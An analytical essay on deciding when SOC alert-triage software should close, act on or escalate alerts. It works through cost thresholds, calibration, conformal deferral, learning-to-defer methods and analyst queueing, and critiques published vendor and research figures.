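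Elastic reports that closing an alert through the first agent takes about a minute, while an analyst takes 15 minutes or more, and that a full investigation takes under 3 minutes instead of 30. Jewitt's *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* reports that investigating an alert on a Windows machine costs $0.69 with specialised agents and $3.42 with one general agent. Elastic sells this software, and none of these figures measures how many attacks the pipeline closes by mistake.

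In August 2026, Elastic also reported that its agents' verdicts matched the analysts' reasons for closing a case 92% of the time, up from 60%. The team had kept the same models but given them more context, including the guide that engineers write for each detection rule and the outcomes of recent cases. Some of the agreement may be deference, because analysts could read the AI's verdict before recording their own, and Elastic later added a button that accepts it with one click. The match rate also doesn't distinguish harmless alerts that the agents called suspicious from attacks that they called harmless.

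Musquez, an automation engineer at Elastic, has since described how its SOC decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own, with accuracy broken down by confidence level. In version 9.5 of the product, automatic closure is off by default, and customers can turn it on only for false positives above a confidence threshold they set. According to *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (Pogorelec, 2026), the next version offers manual, assisted and supervised levels of autonomy, and only the supervised level allows selected actions without prior approval.

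### A cost rule for three outcomes

A customer who has to choose such a threshold can start from how bad each outcome would be. C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise printed characters, worked out the general rule in 1970. Chow let the machine reject a character it could not read reliably and leave it to a person, which is now called the reject option. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a rejection as a loss of t, the machine should answer only when the chance that its best answer is wrong is below t.

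In incident response, the two kinds of error have different costs, so Chow's rule becomes two thresholds. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack. Suppose a missed attack costs $50,000, a false containment $2,000 and a review $25. If analysts never make mistakes, the expected cost in dollars is 50,000p for closing the alert, 2,000(1 − p) for acting on it and 25 for escalating it.

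Closing is cheaper than escalating when 50,000p < 25, which means p < 0.0005. Acting is cheaper than escalating when 2,000(1 − p) < 25, which means p > 0.9875. The software should escalate everything in between. This band covers nearly all values of p because escalating gives a definite answer for only $25.

Real analysts make mistakes. Suppose they miss 10% of the attacks they review and wrongly contain 5% of the harmless cases. Escalation then costs the review plus the expected cost of both errors:

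25 + p × 0.10 × 50,000 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 2,000 = 125 + 4,900p.

Closing is now cheaper than escalating when 50,000p < 125 + 4,900p, which simplifies to 45,100p < 125, or p < 0.0028. Acting is cheaper than escalating when 2,000 − 2,000p < 125 + 4,900p, which simplifies to 1,875 < 6,900p, or p > 0.27.

| p | Close | Act | Escalate, perfect analyst | Escalate, fallible analyst | Cheapest with a fallible analyst |
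|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $5 | $2,000 | $25 | $125 | Close |
| 0.001 | $50 | $1,998 | $25 | $130 | Close |
| 0.05 | $2,500 | $1,900 | $25 | $370 | Escalate |
| 0.5 | $25,000 | $1,000 | $25 | $2,575 | Act |
| 0.99 | $49,500 | $20 | $25 | $4,976 | Act |

Analyst errors shrink the escalated band from both ends. Near the bottom, almost every escalated alert is harmless, and a 5% chance of a $2,000 mistake adds about $100 to the $25 cost of each review. Near the top, most escalated alerts are attacks, and a 10% chance of missing one adds up to $5,000 in expected cost, which is more than the cost of containing a legitimate machine. At p = 0.5, the software should therefore contain the machine, even though it may well be legitimate, because the analyst's errors would cost more on average.

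The upper threshold depends heavily on how often analysts miss attacks. If they missed 1% instead of 10%, it would rise from 0.27 to 0.78, while the lower threshold would hardly move. Few SOCs know their analysts' miss rate that precisely, so the upper threshold is only a rough guide. The rule also leaves out the harm caused by delay, which would lower the upper threshold, and assumes that analysts are equally reliable on every case. They are probably worse at ambiguous cases, where the software is also less reliable.

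The number of alerts in each band depends on the base rate. In the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, an average alert has p = 0.0001, so the rule would close it with no further evidence. The Elastic example of 48 false positives in 50 gives a p of up to 0.04, well inside the escalated band. A SOC that set its target by copying another SOC's share of automated alerts could make bad decisions, even if both had the same tools and costs.

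If a SOC had no analysts to review alerts, the rule would have a single threshold of 2,000 / 52,000, or about 4%, in the same form as the break-even for acting first. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a rule of this form to choose between closing and escalating. In its example, a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, so any alert with a probability above 1/11, or 0.0909, is escalated. The paper adds a safety rule that escalates alerts below the threshold if they have "high uncertainty", defined as a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. Every alert in that range is already above 0.0909, so the safety rule has no effect. A safety margin belongs around the threshold, where the decision is closest, but it is easy to put it around 0.5 because that looks like the point of greatest doubt.

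### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule works only if p is a true probability, and a model's raw score usually isn't one. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted event happens. For example, about 90% of the alerts it scores at 0.9 are attacks. A model can rank alerts perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if all its scores are twice as high as they should be.

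Training data are a common cause of miscalibrated scores. Attacks are rare, so developers often train a detector on a sample in which half the alerts are attacks. Suppose such a detector scores an alert at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of live alerts are attacks, the starting odds are 1 to 99, not the 1 to 1 of the training sample. Multiplying 9 by 1/99 gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. With the fallible analysts above, the software should escalate this alert, but it would contain the machine if it relied on the raw score.

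To measure calibration, a team groups alerts with known outcomes by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that were attacks. Plotting the two gives a reliability diagram, on which a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap across the groups, weighted by their size. The Brier score averages the squared error of each prediction. A score of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the alert was an attack and 0.81 if it was harmless.

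A low calibration error does not make a model useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can have zero calibration error if it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. A detector that scored every alert at the base rate of real attacks would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores could not distinguish attacks from false alarms.

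Repairing calibration means learning a correction from labelled alerts that the model did not train on. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Isotonic regression instead fits a series of steps that can only rise, so it is more flexible but needs more data. Neither method reverses the model's ranking of alerts, so neither can fix a model that ranks attacks below harmless alerts.

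Chowdhury and Tanvir applied Platt scaling to one classifier and isotonic regression to another, using UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic with simulated attacks. In their simulation, calibrated probabilities with the cost-based threshold of 0.0909 reduced losses by orders of magnitude, compared with raw scores and a threshold of 0.7. But lowering the threshold alone would catch many more attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how much calibration contributed.

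Calibration is hardest to check at the lower threshold, below which alerts are closed automatically. If 0.28% of alerts near the threshold are attacks, a team would have to label about 3,600 alerts to find ten attacks. At 0.05%, the threshold for perfect analysts, it would have to label 20,000. Serious errors here can also have little effect on average measures of calibration. If a detector gives a probability of 0.001 when the true probability is 0.01, it adds only 0.009 to the calibration error but misses ten times as many attacks as expected.

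### Confidence from language models

General tests suggest caution in using a language model's stated confidence as p. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models how sure they were of their answers. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline. In software security, *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found three models consistently overconfident that code was secure, so a check that accepted any code with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 would have passed some insecure code.

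The best evidence from alert triage comes from CrowdStrike and concerns a different signal, the probability that a model internally assigns to each word it might output next. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to reason about an alert from a Windows machine before labelling it malicious or benign. The model had usually written its conclusion by the end of its reasoning, so it assigned almost 100% probability to the label that followed, whether the conclusion was right or wrong. This made the probability useless as a measure of confidence.

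They therefore gave a second model the alert, the reasoning and the label, and had it judge whether the label was correct. Without further training, this judge gave nearly every label a confidence of about 0.73. No threshold could therefore separate out a group of benign labels that was right 98% of the time, the level at which CrowdStrike's analysts felt comfortable closing alerts automatically. With a judge trained on examples of correct and incorrect labels, the system could close 80% of benign alerts at 98% precision on two weeks of validation data.

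Precision fell to 90.8% in the following week, which Khanna and colleagues had kept for the final test. Of every 1,000 alerts the system would have closed, about 92 were malicious, compared with a target of 20. They attribute the fall to differences between the two periods, which made the first model less accurate. Selection may also explain some of it, because they used the validation weeks both to choose the version of the judge and to set the threshold. A simpler model that gave a label without reasoning was safer for unattended closure, with precision holding at 98.3% in the test week, but it could close only 22% of benign alerts, compared with 65% for the reasoning system.

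Even the 98% target is lenient under the cost rule. If 2% of closed alerts are malicious and each of those costs $50,000, closures cost an average of $1,000 each. Khanna and colleagues estimate that a review takes about an hour, so it might cost $100. Automatic closure at 98% would then save money only if a missed malicious alert cost less than about $5,000 on average. It could well cost less than that if most malicious alerts are minor infections, but a SOC should check before adopting the figure.

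General-purpose models did worse than the specially trained one. Given the same records with no further training, Claude Opus 4.6 classified 67% of a sample correctly and labelled more than half of the malicious alerts benign. Anthropic has since released stronger models. The test also supplied only the alert record, while the improvement at Elastic came from adding context. For a SOC that uses a general-purpose model, looking up the history of the user and the detection rule may help more than asking the model to rate its confidence.

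### Error budgets and conformal deferral

A SOC can also set its thresholds without estimating p or any costs, by deciding how many errors of each kind it will tolerate. In *Dual-Threshold Conformal Deferral for Trustworthy Security Alert Triage* (2026), software closes alerts that score below a lower threshold, treats those above an upper threshold as attacks without asking an analyst, and escalates the rest. The error budget β limits the share of real attacks that the software closes, and α limits the share of harmless alerts that it treats as attacks.

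The team sets both thresholds using a calibration set of labelled alerts that were not used to train the model. Suppose the set contains 999 real attacks and β is 1%. In the standard version of the method, the team ranks the attacks by score and places the lower threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If the next real attack comes from the same source as these 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 10 in 1,000, or 1%, chance of landing in one of the ten lowest places, where the software would close it. The team sets the upper threshold in the same way, using the highest-scoring harmless alerts.

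This argument needs no assumption about the model, which could be poorly calibrated or even useless. A useless model would leave most alerts between the two thresholds, and these go to analysts. The method does need at least 99 labelled attacks in the calibration set to support a 1% budget, and many organisations have never confirmed that many of their own. With fewer, even a threshold set at the lowest-scoring attack cannot guarantee that the budget is met, so the software must not close any alerts.

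The guarantee limits the false negative rate, the share of attacks that the software closes, to β on average. The chance that a particular closed alert is an attack is the false omission rate for similar alerts, which depends on the base rate and can exceed 1%. With 10 attacks among 100,000 alerts, a 1% budget allows 0.1 missed attacks on average, but with 30,000 attacks it allows 300. The guarantee also applies to attacks as a whole rather than to each type, so the software could stay within its budget while closing every instance of a rare technique that made up less than 1% of attacks.

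The average is also over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. With any one set of 999 attacks, the true miss rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. And the argument fails if new attacks stop resembling those in the calibration set, which attackers try to make happen.

The paper reports a test of the method on an AI agent that investigated alerts in a simulated SOC. With both budgets at 1%, the software settled 73.7% of alerts alone. It treated 0.99% of harmless alerts as attacks and closed 1.01% of real attacks, so both error rates were almost exactly as intended. It escalated the other 26% or so, and about half of those were real threats. At least an eighth of the simulated alerts must therefore have been threats. That is a far higher base rate than in most queues of raw alerts, so the automated share may not carry over to a real SOC.

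A harder test applied four classifiers trained on network traffic from 2017 to a related collection from 2018. After recalibration on labelled data from the new collection, the share of alerts escalated rose to between 79% and 99% for the worst-affected classifiers. This kind of failure is useful because a team would notice at once that automation had almost stopped, but it only appears if the team recalibrates. Without fresh labels, the old thresholds would stay in place and nothing would show that the guarantee no longer held. Conformal thresholds would have had the same problem with the week-to-week change that CrowdStrike saw.

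### How much danger the uncertain cases hold

An alert that the software cannot classify may well be a threat. Half of the alerts escalated in the simulated SOC were threats, and a test of an older system called DeepCase found an even higher share. DeepCase groups sequences of alerts into clusters, which analysts label. It then gives new alerts the label of the nearest cluster, but leaves an alert unscored if its model's confidence is too low or no cluster is close enough.

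In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) compared DeepCase with their own system on alerts from simulated networks that the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) had attacked in several stages. Of the 127,152 alerts in each round of testing, DeepCase left only about 7% unscored (8,558 on average), but about three-quarters of those (6,389) were malicious.

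DeepCase's performance therefore depends on what happens to those alerts. It recognised 93.2% of malicious alerts if the unscored ones are excluded, but only 67% if they count as missed. Turcotte and colleagues counted them as missed to assess both systems on every alert. That approach is harsh if analysts review the unscored alerts promptly, but fair if the alerts sit at the bottom of a queue that nobody finishes. A SOC should send alerts without a score to an analyst with reasonable priority, and no playbook should treat a missing score as zero.

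These results come from simulations with many attacks, so the exact shares will differ elsewhere. Still, a plausible reason for the pattern is that harmless activity repeats every day and software learns to recognise it, while a new attack is more likely to look unfamiliar.

Vendors' headline figures can leave out the uncertain cases too. Microsoft's Guided Response, launched in 2024, recommends whether an analyst should treat an incident as a real attack, a false alarm or harmless activity that the detector identified correctly. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) gives the system's triage performance in its introduction as 87% precision and 41% recall, but its detailed results show that these figures come from different measurements. In offline tests, the model had 87% precision and 86% recall. For live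 use, Microsoft sought higher precision by showing a recommendation only where it expected to be right 90% of the time. This covered 41% of incidents and left the other 59% without a recommendation.

In the detailed results, Freitas and Gharib describe the most serious mistake, classing a real attack as harmless or a false alarm, as rare, at 2.4%. That figure could mislead a SOC considering automatic closure, because it is 220 mistakes out of all 9,160 incidents tested in one region. Only 1,149 of those incidents were real attacks, so the false negative rate was 19%. The offline model would have been wrong on about 2.7% of the incidents it dismissed. That may be tolerable in advice to an analyst, but at $50,000 per missed attack it would be far too high for closing incidents without review. Freitas and Gharib did not propose doing that, and they considered full automation often impractical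 because it would need a confidence of around 99%.

Microsoft has since extended Guided Response with TITAN, which looks for connections between the addresses or senders in an incident and known attackers. Zeevi (2025), in *Introducing TITAN-Powered Recommendations in Security Copilot Guided Response*, reports that TITAN improved precision and produced recommendations for incidents that previously had none, but gives no figures for either improvement. It is therefore unclear how far coverage has risen above 41%.

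## Fitting escalations to analysts' skill and time

When software uses a threshold on its score to decide which alerts to escalate, analysts receive the alerts it is least likely to get right. This helps only if an analyst is more likely than the software to get them right and reaches them before the attacker has finished. A junior analyst may do no better than the software on a heavily disguised command, and a correct verdict is no use if it comes two days after ransomware has encrypted the laptop.

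### Learning to defer

Chow's reject option charges the same price for every escalation, whatever the case and whoever receives it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed price with the loss from the human's own mistakes on that case, and called the approach learning to defer. The software learns from past cases for which the team has both the human's verdict and the truth. Training minimises this quantity, added up over all the cases:

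(1 − s) × ℓ(y, m) + s × ℓ(y, h)

Here y is the truth, m is the software's verdict and h is the analyst's. The function ℓ gives the loss from a verdict, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The switch s is 1 if the software escalates the case and 0 if it decides alone, so only one of the two terms counts for each case. The total loss is the loss from the software's mistakes on the cases it keeps plus the loss from the analyst's mistakes on the cases she receives. The reject option has the same formula with a constant in place of ℓ(y, h).

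Suppose a SOC receives 100 disguised commands and 100 unusual sign-ins. The software judges 70% of the commands correctly, but the junior analyst on duty judges only 60% correctly. On the sign-ins, the software is right 85% of the time and the analyst 97%, because she can phone the employee. One version of the system escalates an alert whenever the software's chance of being right is below 80%, and the other has learned how accurate the analyst is.

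| | Software right | Analyst right | Confidence threshold of 80% | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 disguised commands | 70% | 60% | Escalate, 40 errors | Keep, 30 errors |
| 100 unusual sign-ins | 85% | 97% | Keep, 15 errors | Escalate, 3 errors |
| Total | | | 55 errors | 33 errors |

The analyst reviews 100 cases either way, but the confidence threshold doesn't select the 100 where her review would help most. Madras and colleagues make the same point with the example of a doctor who is even worse than the software at recognising melanomas without pigment. The software should handle those cases even though its confidence is low.

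Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule when every mistake counts the same. The software should escalate if

P(analyst is right | x) ≥ P(software's best answer is right | x),

where x is everything the software can see about the case. The analyst may have other information, such as what the employee told her on the phone. The software doesn't need that information, only an estimate of how often she is right on cases that look like this one. In their method, "escalate" becomes one more answer the classifier can give, beside "attack" and "harmless", so an existing neural network needs only an extra output and a different training loss. They proved that this loss is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the best rule. Consistency guarantees less for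 a simple model. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) cites an example by Long and Servedio in which a consistent loss left a linear classifier making errors that an inconsistent one eliminated.

A SOC would probably have more trouble with its data than with the choice of loss. It has plenty of analysts' verdicts but has confirmed few of them. If it treated the verdicts as the truth, the analysts would appear never to make mistakes. Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer is equivalent to the reject option when the human's loss is the same on every case, so the SOC would end up with an ordinary confidence threshold.

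Researchers also disagree about whether to train the classifier and the escalation rule together. Mozannar and Sontag favour this because a classifier of limited capacity can then specialise in cases where the human is weak, rather than in those it will pass on. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that such a classifier performs worst on the cases it normally passes on, which it must handle itself when people are unavailable. For a SOC thinly staffed at night, this objection seems decisive. If the team first trains the classifier on every kind of case, the escalation rule can still take analysts' strengths into account.

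Alves and colleagues do this with three parts. A classifier estimates whether a case is fraudulent, a second model estimates how likely each team member is to judge it correctly, and an optimiser assigns a whole batch of cases at the lowest expected cost without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Without these limits, the best analyst would receive every case. Suppose a senior analyst is right 95% of the time on both commands and sign-ins, while a junior is right on 70% of commands and 90% of sign-ins. If there are 100 cases of each type and each analyst can take 100, giving the senior the commands and the junior the sign-ins produces 15 errors, while the reverse produces 35.

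The second model needs only one person's verdict on each past case, which most SOCs already have. In tests on financial fraud alerts, the method reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. But each test team consisted of nine simulated analysts whose error patterns the researchers had set, so a real team could benefit more or less.

### L2DHF, a version for security alerts

*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to a security operations centre (SOC). Its system, Learning to Defer with Human Feedback (L2DHF), updates its escalation rule as analysts respond. The system ranks alerts by severity and does not close or contain anything, but a critical alert mislabelled "normal" could go uninvestigated, as if it had been closed.

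Four classifiers first jointly label each alert's severity as critical, high, medium, low or normal. L2DHF then looks for a match among stored alerts that analysts have already checked. If it finds one, it uses the analyst's label and processes the alert no further. For the remaining alerts, a reinforcement-learning agent, software that learns by trial and reward, either accepts the classifiers' label or escalates the alert. It bases this decision on that label and the alert's similarity to stored alerts of each severity. When an analyst checks an escalated alert, L2DHF stores her label and uses it to determine the agent's reward.

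When the agent escalates an alert and the analyst corrects its label, the agent gains 9 points if the alert is actually critical, 7 if it is high, 5 if it is medium, 3 if it is low and 1 if it is normal. The agent loses 5 points if it escalates an alert that the classifiers labelled correctly. It scores 0 if it accepts a label, even a wrong one.

That last choice means the agent can leave a critical alert unescalated even when the alert is fairly likely to be mislabelled. Let p be the chance that a critical alert has the wrong label. Counting only the immediate reward, escalating pays off if 9p > 5(1 − p), or p > 5/14, which is about 36%. An agent following this rule would not escalate a critical alert that had a 30% chance of being mislabelled. To lower the threshold to 5%, the reward for correcting a critical alert would have to rise from 9 points to 95. Jalalvand and colleagues say that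 users can adjust the rewards, and a SOC should do so.

They simulated 12 weeks of work with an average of 400 alerts an hour and one analyst, who had 48 minutes in each hour for reviews lasting between 1 and 4.5 minutes. The alerts came from UNSW-NB15 and a similar public collection, CICIDS2017. These are the shares of critical alerts with the right label:

| | Classifiers alone | Static deferral | L2DHF |
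|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.841 | 0.864 | 0.977 |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.624 | 0.600 | 1.0 |

The experiment used the datasets' labels as the analyst's verdicts, so the analyst never made a mistake. Madras and colleagues proved that with such an analyst, learned deferral is no different from the reject option. The experiment therefore measures how well the agent allocates 48 minutes of perfect review, but can't show any benefit from knowing where analysts are weak. In a real SOC, the system would also store an analyst's wrong verdict and apply it to every later alert that matched. The "static deferral" in the comparison is a confidence threshold that escalates an alert unless at least three of the four classifiers agree, so the comparison doesn't show that L2DHF beats the methods of Mozannar and Sontag or Alves and colleagues.

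The result on UNSW-NB15 is the more convincing of the two. The agent processed 99.7% of the critical alerts, and the number mislabelled fell from 1,344 with the classifiers alone to 197. Escalations also fell, from 16 an hour early in the simulation to 10 at the end. However, the agent had time to process so many alerts partly because it skipped every one that the classifiers had labelled normal. The classifiers made no mistakes about normal alerts in this dataset, but a SOC could not know whether the same was true of its own data.

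On CICIDS2017, the agent processed only 348 of the 553 critical alerts (63%) because the analyst's time often ran out. The perfect score covers only those alerts. Jalalvand and colleagues apply the classifiers' average accuracy of 0.624 to the rest, which gives about 0.86 for all critical alerts (0.63 × 1.0 + 0.37 × 0.624).

L2DHF's accuracy on critical alerts may be even lower than 0.86. The classifiers alone labelled about 345 of the 553 critical alerts correctly, the agent processed 348, and L2DHF takes alerts in order of the classifiers' severity labels. In the paper's count of errors, every critical alert that the classifiers got wrong was labelled "normal", which would have put it at the back of the queue. The agent may therefore have processed mostly critical alerts whose labels were already right. If the other 205 were all wrong, L2DHF's accuracy on critical alerts would be 348/553,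 or 0.63, hardly better than with no escalation. The published averages do not show whether 0.86 or 0.63 is closer to the truth. Jalalvand and colleagues suggest saving time by skipping "normal" alerts on this dataset too, but if those 205 were labelled "normal", no analyst would ever see them.

### How many escalations a team can take

Suppose a SOC has 1,000 alerts a day, the software escalates 20% of them, and each escalated case takes an analyst 15 minutes. The 200 cases need 50 hours of work. Two analysts on duty around the clock provide 48 hours, enough for 192 cases, so the backlog grows by 8 cases a day. After a month it reaches 240, and a new case waits about 30 hours. If the software escalated 16% instead, the 160 cases would need 40 hours.

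The 15 minutes is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) notes that there is no standard way to measure analysts' effort, and that most industry figures give elapsed time, which can include waiting, instead of time spent working. Other figures in this field range from up to 4.5 minutes in the L2DHF simulation to 15 minutes or more at Elastic and about an hour at CrowdStrike. At an hour each, the same 200 cases would take 200 hours. A SOC should time a few dozen of its own cases before it sets an escalation threshold.

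Having slightly more hours than work is not enough either, because alerts arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. Let u be utilisation, the share of the analysts' available time that reviews take up. If alerts arrive at random, review times vary widely around 15 minutes and two analysts share one queue, a standard formula gives

average wait = 15 minutes × u² / (1 − u²).

As u approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

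| Share escalated | Cases a day | Work in hours | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 25 | 52% | 6 minutes |
| 16% | 160 | 40 | 83% | 34 minutes |
| 18% | 180 | 45 | 94% | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 19% | 190 | 47.5 | 99% | 11 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | 200 | 50 | 104% | Keeps growing |

Raising the escalation rate from 16% to 19% adds only 30 cases a day but makes the average wait about 20 times longer, because a team with little spare time recovers slowly from a burst of cases. Ten extra cases arriving together take two and a half hours of work. At 16%, the analysts have 8 spare hours a day and catch up in less than a shift. At 19%, they have half an hour a day to spare and need five days, during which another burst will probably arrive.

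*Adaptive Alert Management for Balancing Optimal Performance among Distributed CSOCs*, by Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, describes a simulation with inputs from the literature and conversations with SOC operators. Some of those inputs are close to this limit. At one of the three simulated sites, ten analysts spend 80% of their time on alerts and take 15 seconds over each, so they can handle 1,920 an hour. About 1,915 arrive. An alert at this site normally gets its verdict an hour after it arrives, although examining it takes only 15 seconds. The paper explains that SOCs don't usually staff much above the arrival rate because analysts would then be idle. But some idle time keeps waits short when alerts arrive in bursts.

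Analysts spend the other 20% of their time on training, reports and updating detection rules. With the same allowance, two desks staffed around the clock would provide only 38.4 hours a day, too few for even the 16% in the example.

Average demand is a poor basis for a rota. Ganesan, Jajodia and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Scheduling of Cybersecurity Analysts for Minimizing Risk Using Reinforcement Learning*, compared fixed staffing for the average day with small daily adjustments, in which a model predicts the number of significant alerts and calls in extra analysts when needed. Adding these analysts reduced the share of significant alerts that nobody analysed thoroughly and spread the risk more evenly between days.

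On-call analysts are expensive, so in Shah and colleagues' approach a site first cancels training and reports and asks managers to help, then passes alerts to sites with shorter queues. Their learned policy moved small batches of alerts early and often, which kept the sites better balanced than rules that waited until one was clearly falling behind. This makes sense because backlogs clear slowly.

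The easiest way to shorten the queue is to escalate fewer alerts, but the team can then miss more attacks. Lowering the escalation rate from 20% to 16% leaves the software to settle another 40 alerts a day. If it closes them all and 1% are real attacks, the team misses another attack every two or three days.

### Letting the threshold follow the queue

A fixed threshold escalates the same kinds of alert however busy analysts are. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied this problem in software that decides which social media posts to remove and which to send to human reviewers. They found static thresholds inefficient because the numbers of posts and reviewers vary. Their alternative escalates a post only if the expected harm from leaving it to the software exceeds the harm from delaying everything else in the queue. They estimate the harm from delay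 using the number of similar posts already waiting.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule of this kind for a language model that sends its answers to human experts when it is unreliable. The system escalates a case if the expected cost of a wrong answer is greater than the cost of a review plus the cost of the future waiting that one more case will cause. That waiting depends on the length of the queue, so the threshold for escalation does too. The system cannot escalate when the queue is full.

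Take the cost rule with perfect analysts. If the queue is so long that another case would cause $100 of expected harm by delaying the others, the effective price of a review rises from $25 to $125, and the threshold for closing rises from 0.0005 to 0.0025. The software would then escalate an alert with a probability of 0.001 on a quiet morning and close the same alert on a busy afternoon. This will be awkward to explain after a breach. But under a fixed threshold, the afternoon alert would join a queue that was too long for anyone to reach it in time, and it would push back better candidates too. (An attacker who knew about the rule could also create a busy afternoon.)

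Software that learns while it works gets feedback only on the cases it escalates. If it overestimates its accuracy on some kind of alert, it stops escalating that kind and never receives the analysts' verdicts that would correct it. Saketos and colleagues counter this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy until enough verdicts have come in. Lykouris and Weng reserve room in the queue for at most one case at a time that is worth reviewing mainly for what the software would learn from it.

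Neither method has been tested in a SOC. Saketos and colleagues used simulations and questions from mathematics and medical examinations, with experts who were always right. In their example with medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts answered each question before the next arrived, but became essential when they were slower. Saketos and colleagues also assume that cases arrive independently, whereas one intrusion can set off dozens of alerts in a few minutes.

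Analyst fatigue is another reason not to rely on a fixed threshold. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) makes the human's accuracy depend on how much work they have already done, and keeps their workload between a lower and an upper limit. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) goes further by simulating experts who drift between perfect accuracy and guessing. A SOC is unlikely to have the data to fit such a model for each analyst, but capping the number of cases per shift would capture part of the benefit.

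### When more review catches fewer attacks

Longer queues are not the only possible drawback of human review. In a model by Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, the more alerts analysts review, the fewer attacks the SOC stops. Software flags some activity as an attack, analysts review a share r of what it flags, and the software acts on the rest without asking. The chance that the SOC acts on an attack is

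D = P × (r × d + 1 − r),

where P is the chance that the software flags the attack and d is the chance that an analyst who reviews it agrees. An attack that an analyst reviews gets through if she wrongly dismisses it, while one that she doesn't review always leads to action. The formula for false alarms is the same, with the corresponding probabilities for harmless activity.

Aljumaily and colleagues set these probabilities to 0.984 and 0.90 for attacks, and to 0.143 and 0.05 for harmless activity.

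| Share of flagged alerts reviewed | Detection | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

Full review therefore almost eliminates false alarms but loses about a tenth of the attacks. The authors conclude that the best amount of review is somewhere between none and all. Their formulas don't support this. Each extra percentage point of review has the same effect on false alarms and lost attacks as the one before, so if adding the first point is worthwhile, adding every later point is too.

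At the 2% attack rate used in the simulation, 200 of every 10,000 events are attacks. The software flags 197 of these attacks and about 1,400 harmless events. At the prices in the cost rule, reviewing another 1% of the flagged alerts saves about $26,600 in false containment and costs about $9,800 in missed attacks and $400 in analysts' time, so analysts should review as many flagged alerts as they can.

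An optimum in the middle does appear if the team chooses which alerts to review, rather than picking them at random as the model assumes. Suppose the 150 flagged alerts with the highest scores contain 120 attacks and 30 harmless events, and the other 1,448 contain 77 attacks and 1,371 harmless events.

| What analysts review | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 197 | 1,401 |
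| 150 alerts at random | 195 | 1,276 |
| The 150 highest-scoring alerts | 185 | 1,373 |
| 1,448 alerts at random | 179 | 195 |
| The 1,448 lowest-scoring alerts | 189 | 99 |
| Everything | 177 | 70 |

Reviewing the lower-scoring 1,448 beats reviewing the same number at random on both counts. It also stops 12 more attacks than full review but causes 29 more false containments, which is worthwhile at the prices above. Aljumaily and colleagues expect reviewing the highest-priority alerts first to generally improve on random selection. If priority means the software's score, this does worse than random selection in their own model, because the analysts occasionally dismiss an obvious attack while the software acts unchecked on the doubtful cases.

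The other assumption, that the software acts on every alert nobody reviews, matters even more. Few SOCs would allow it, since 1,401 of the 1,598 actions would be mistakes. If the software stops only a fraction a of the attacks that analysts don't review, detection is P × (r × d + (1 − r) × a), and more review raises it whenever d is greater than a. With d at 0.90, review would lower detection only if the software stopped more than 90% of unreviewed attacks. If unreviewed alerts sit in a queue, a is zero, and reviewing a quarter of all alerts gives a detection rate of 0.22 instead of 0.959.

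Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, and that they have not tested the model on real incidents. They also chose the value for the analysts' accuracy, which real measurements could easily contradict. Their result is still a useful warning to a SOC whose automation is already very good at recognising one kind of attack, such as common ransomware. Requiring an analyst's approval for the response could let some of those attacks through, even if the analyst answered at once.

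### Cases nobody reaches in time

Every SOC will sometimes have escalated cases that no one has opened, and it needs to decide in advance what happens to them. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, sizes its default team for 80% utilisation and still has a category for alerts that expire. A SOC needs a similar deadline for each kind of case. The deadline might be 20 minutes for a possible intruder on a laptop, since breakout times average about half an hour, while a policy violation could wait until Monday.

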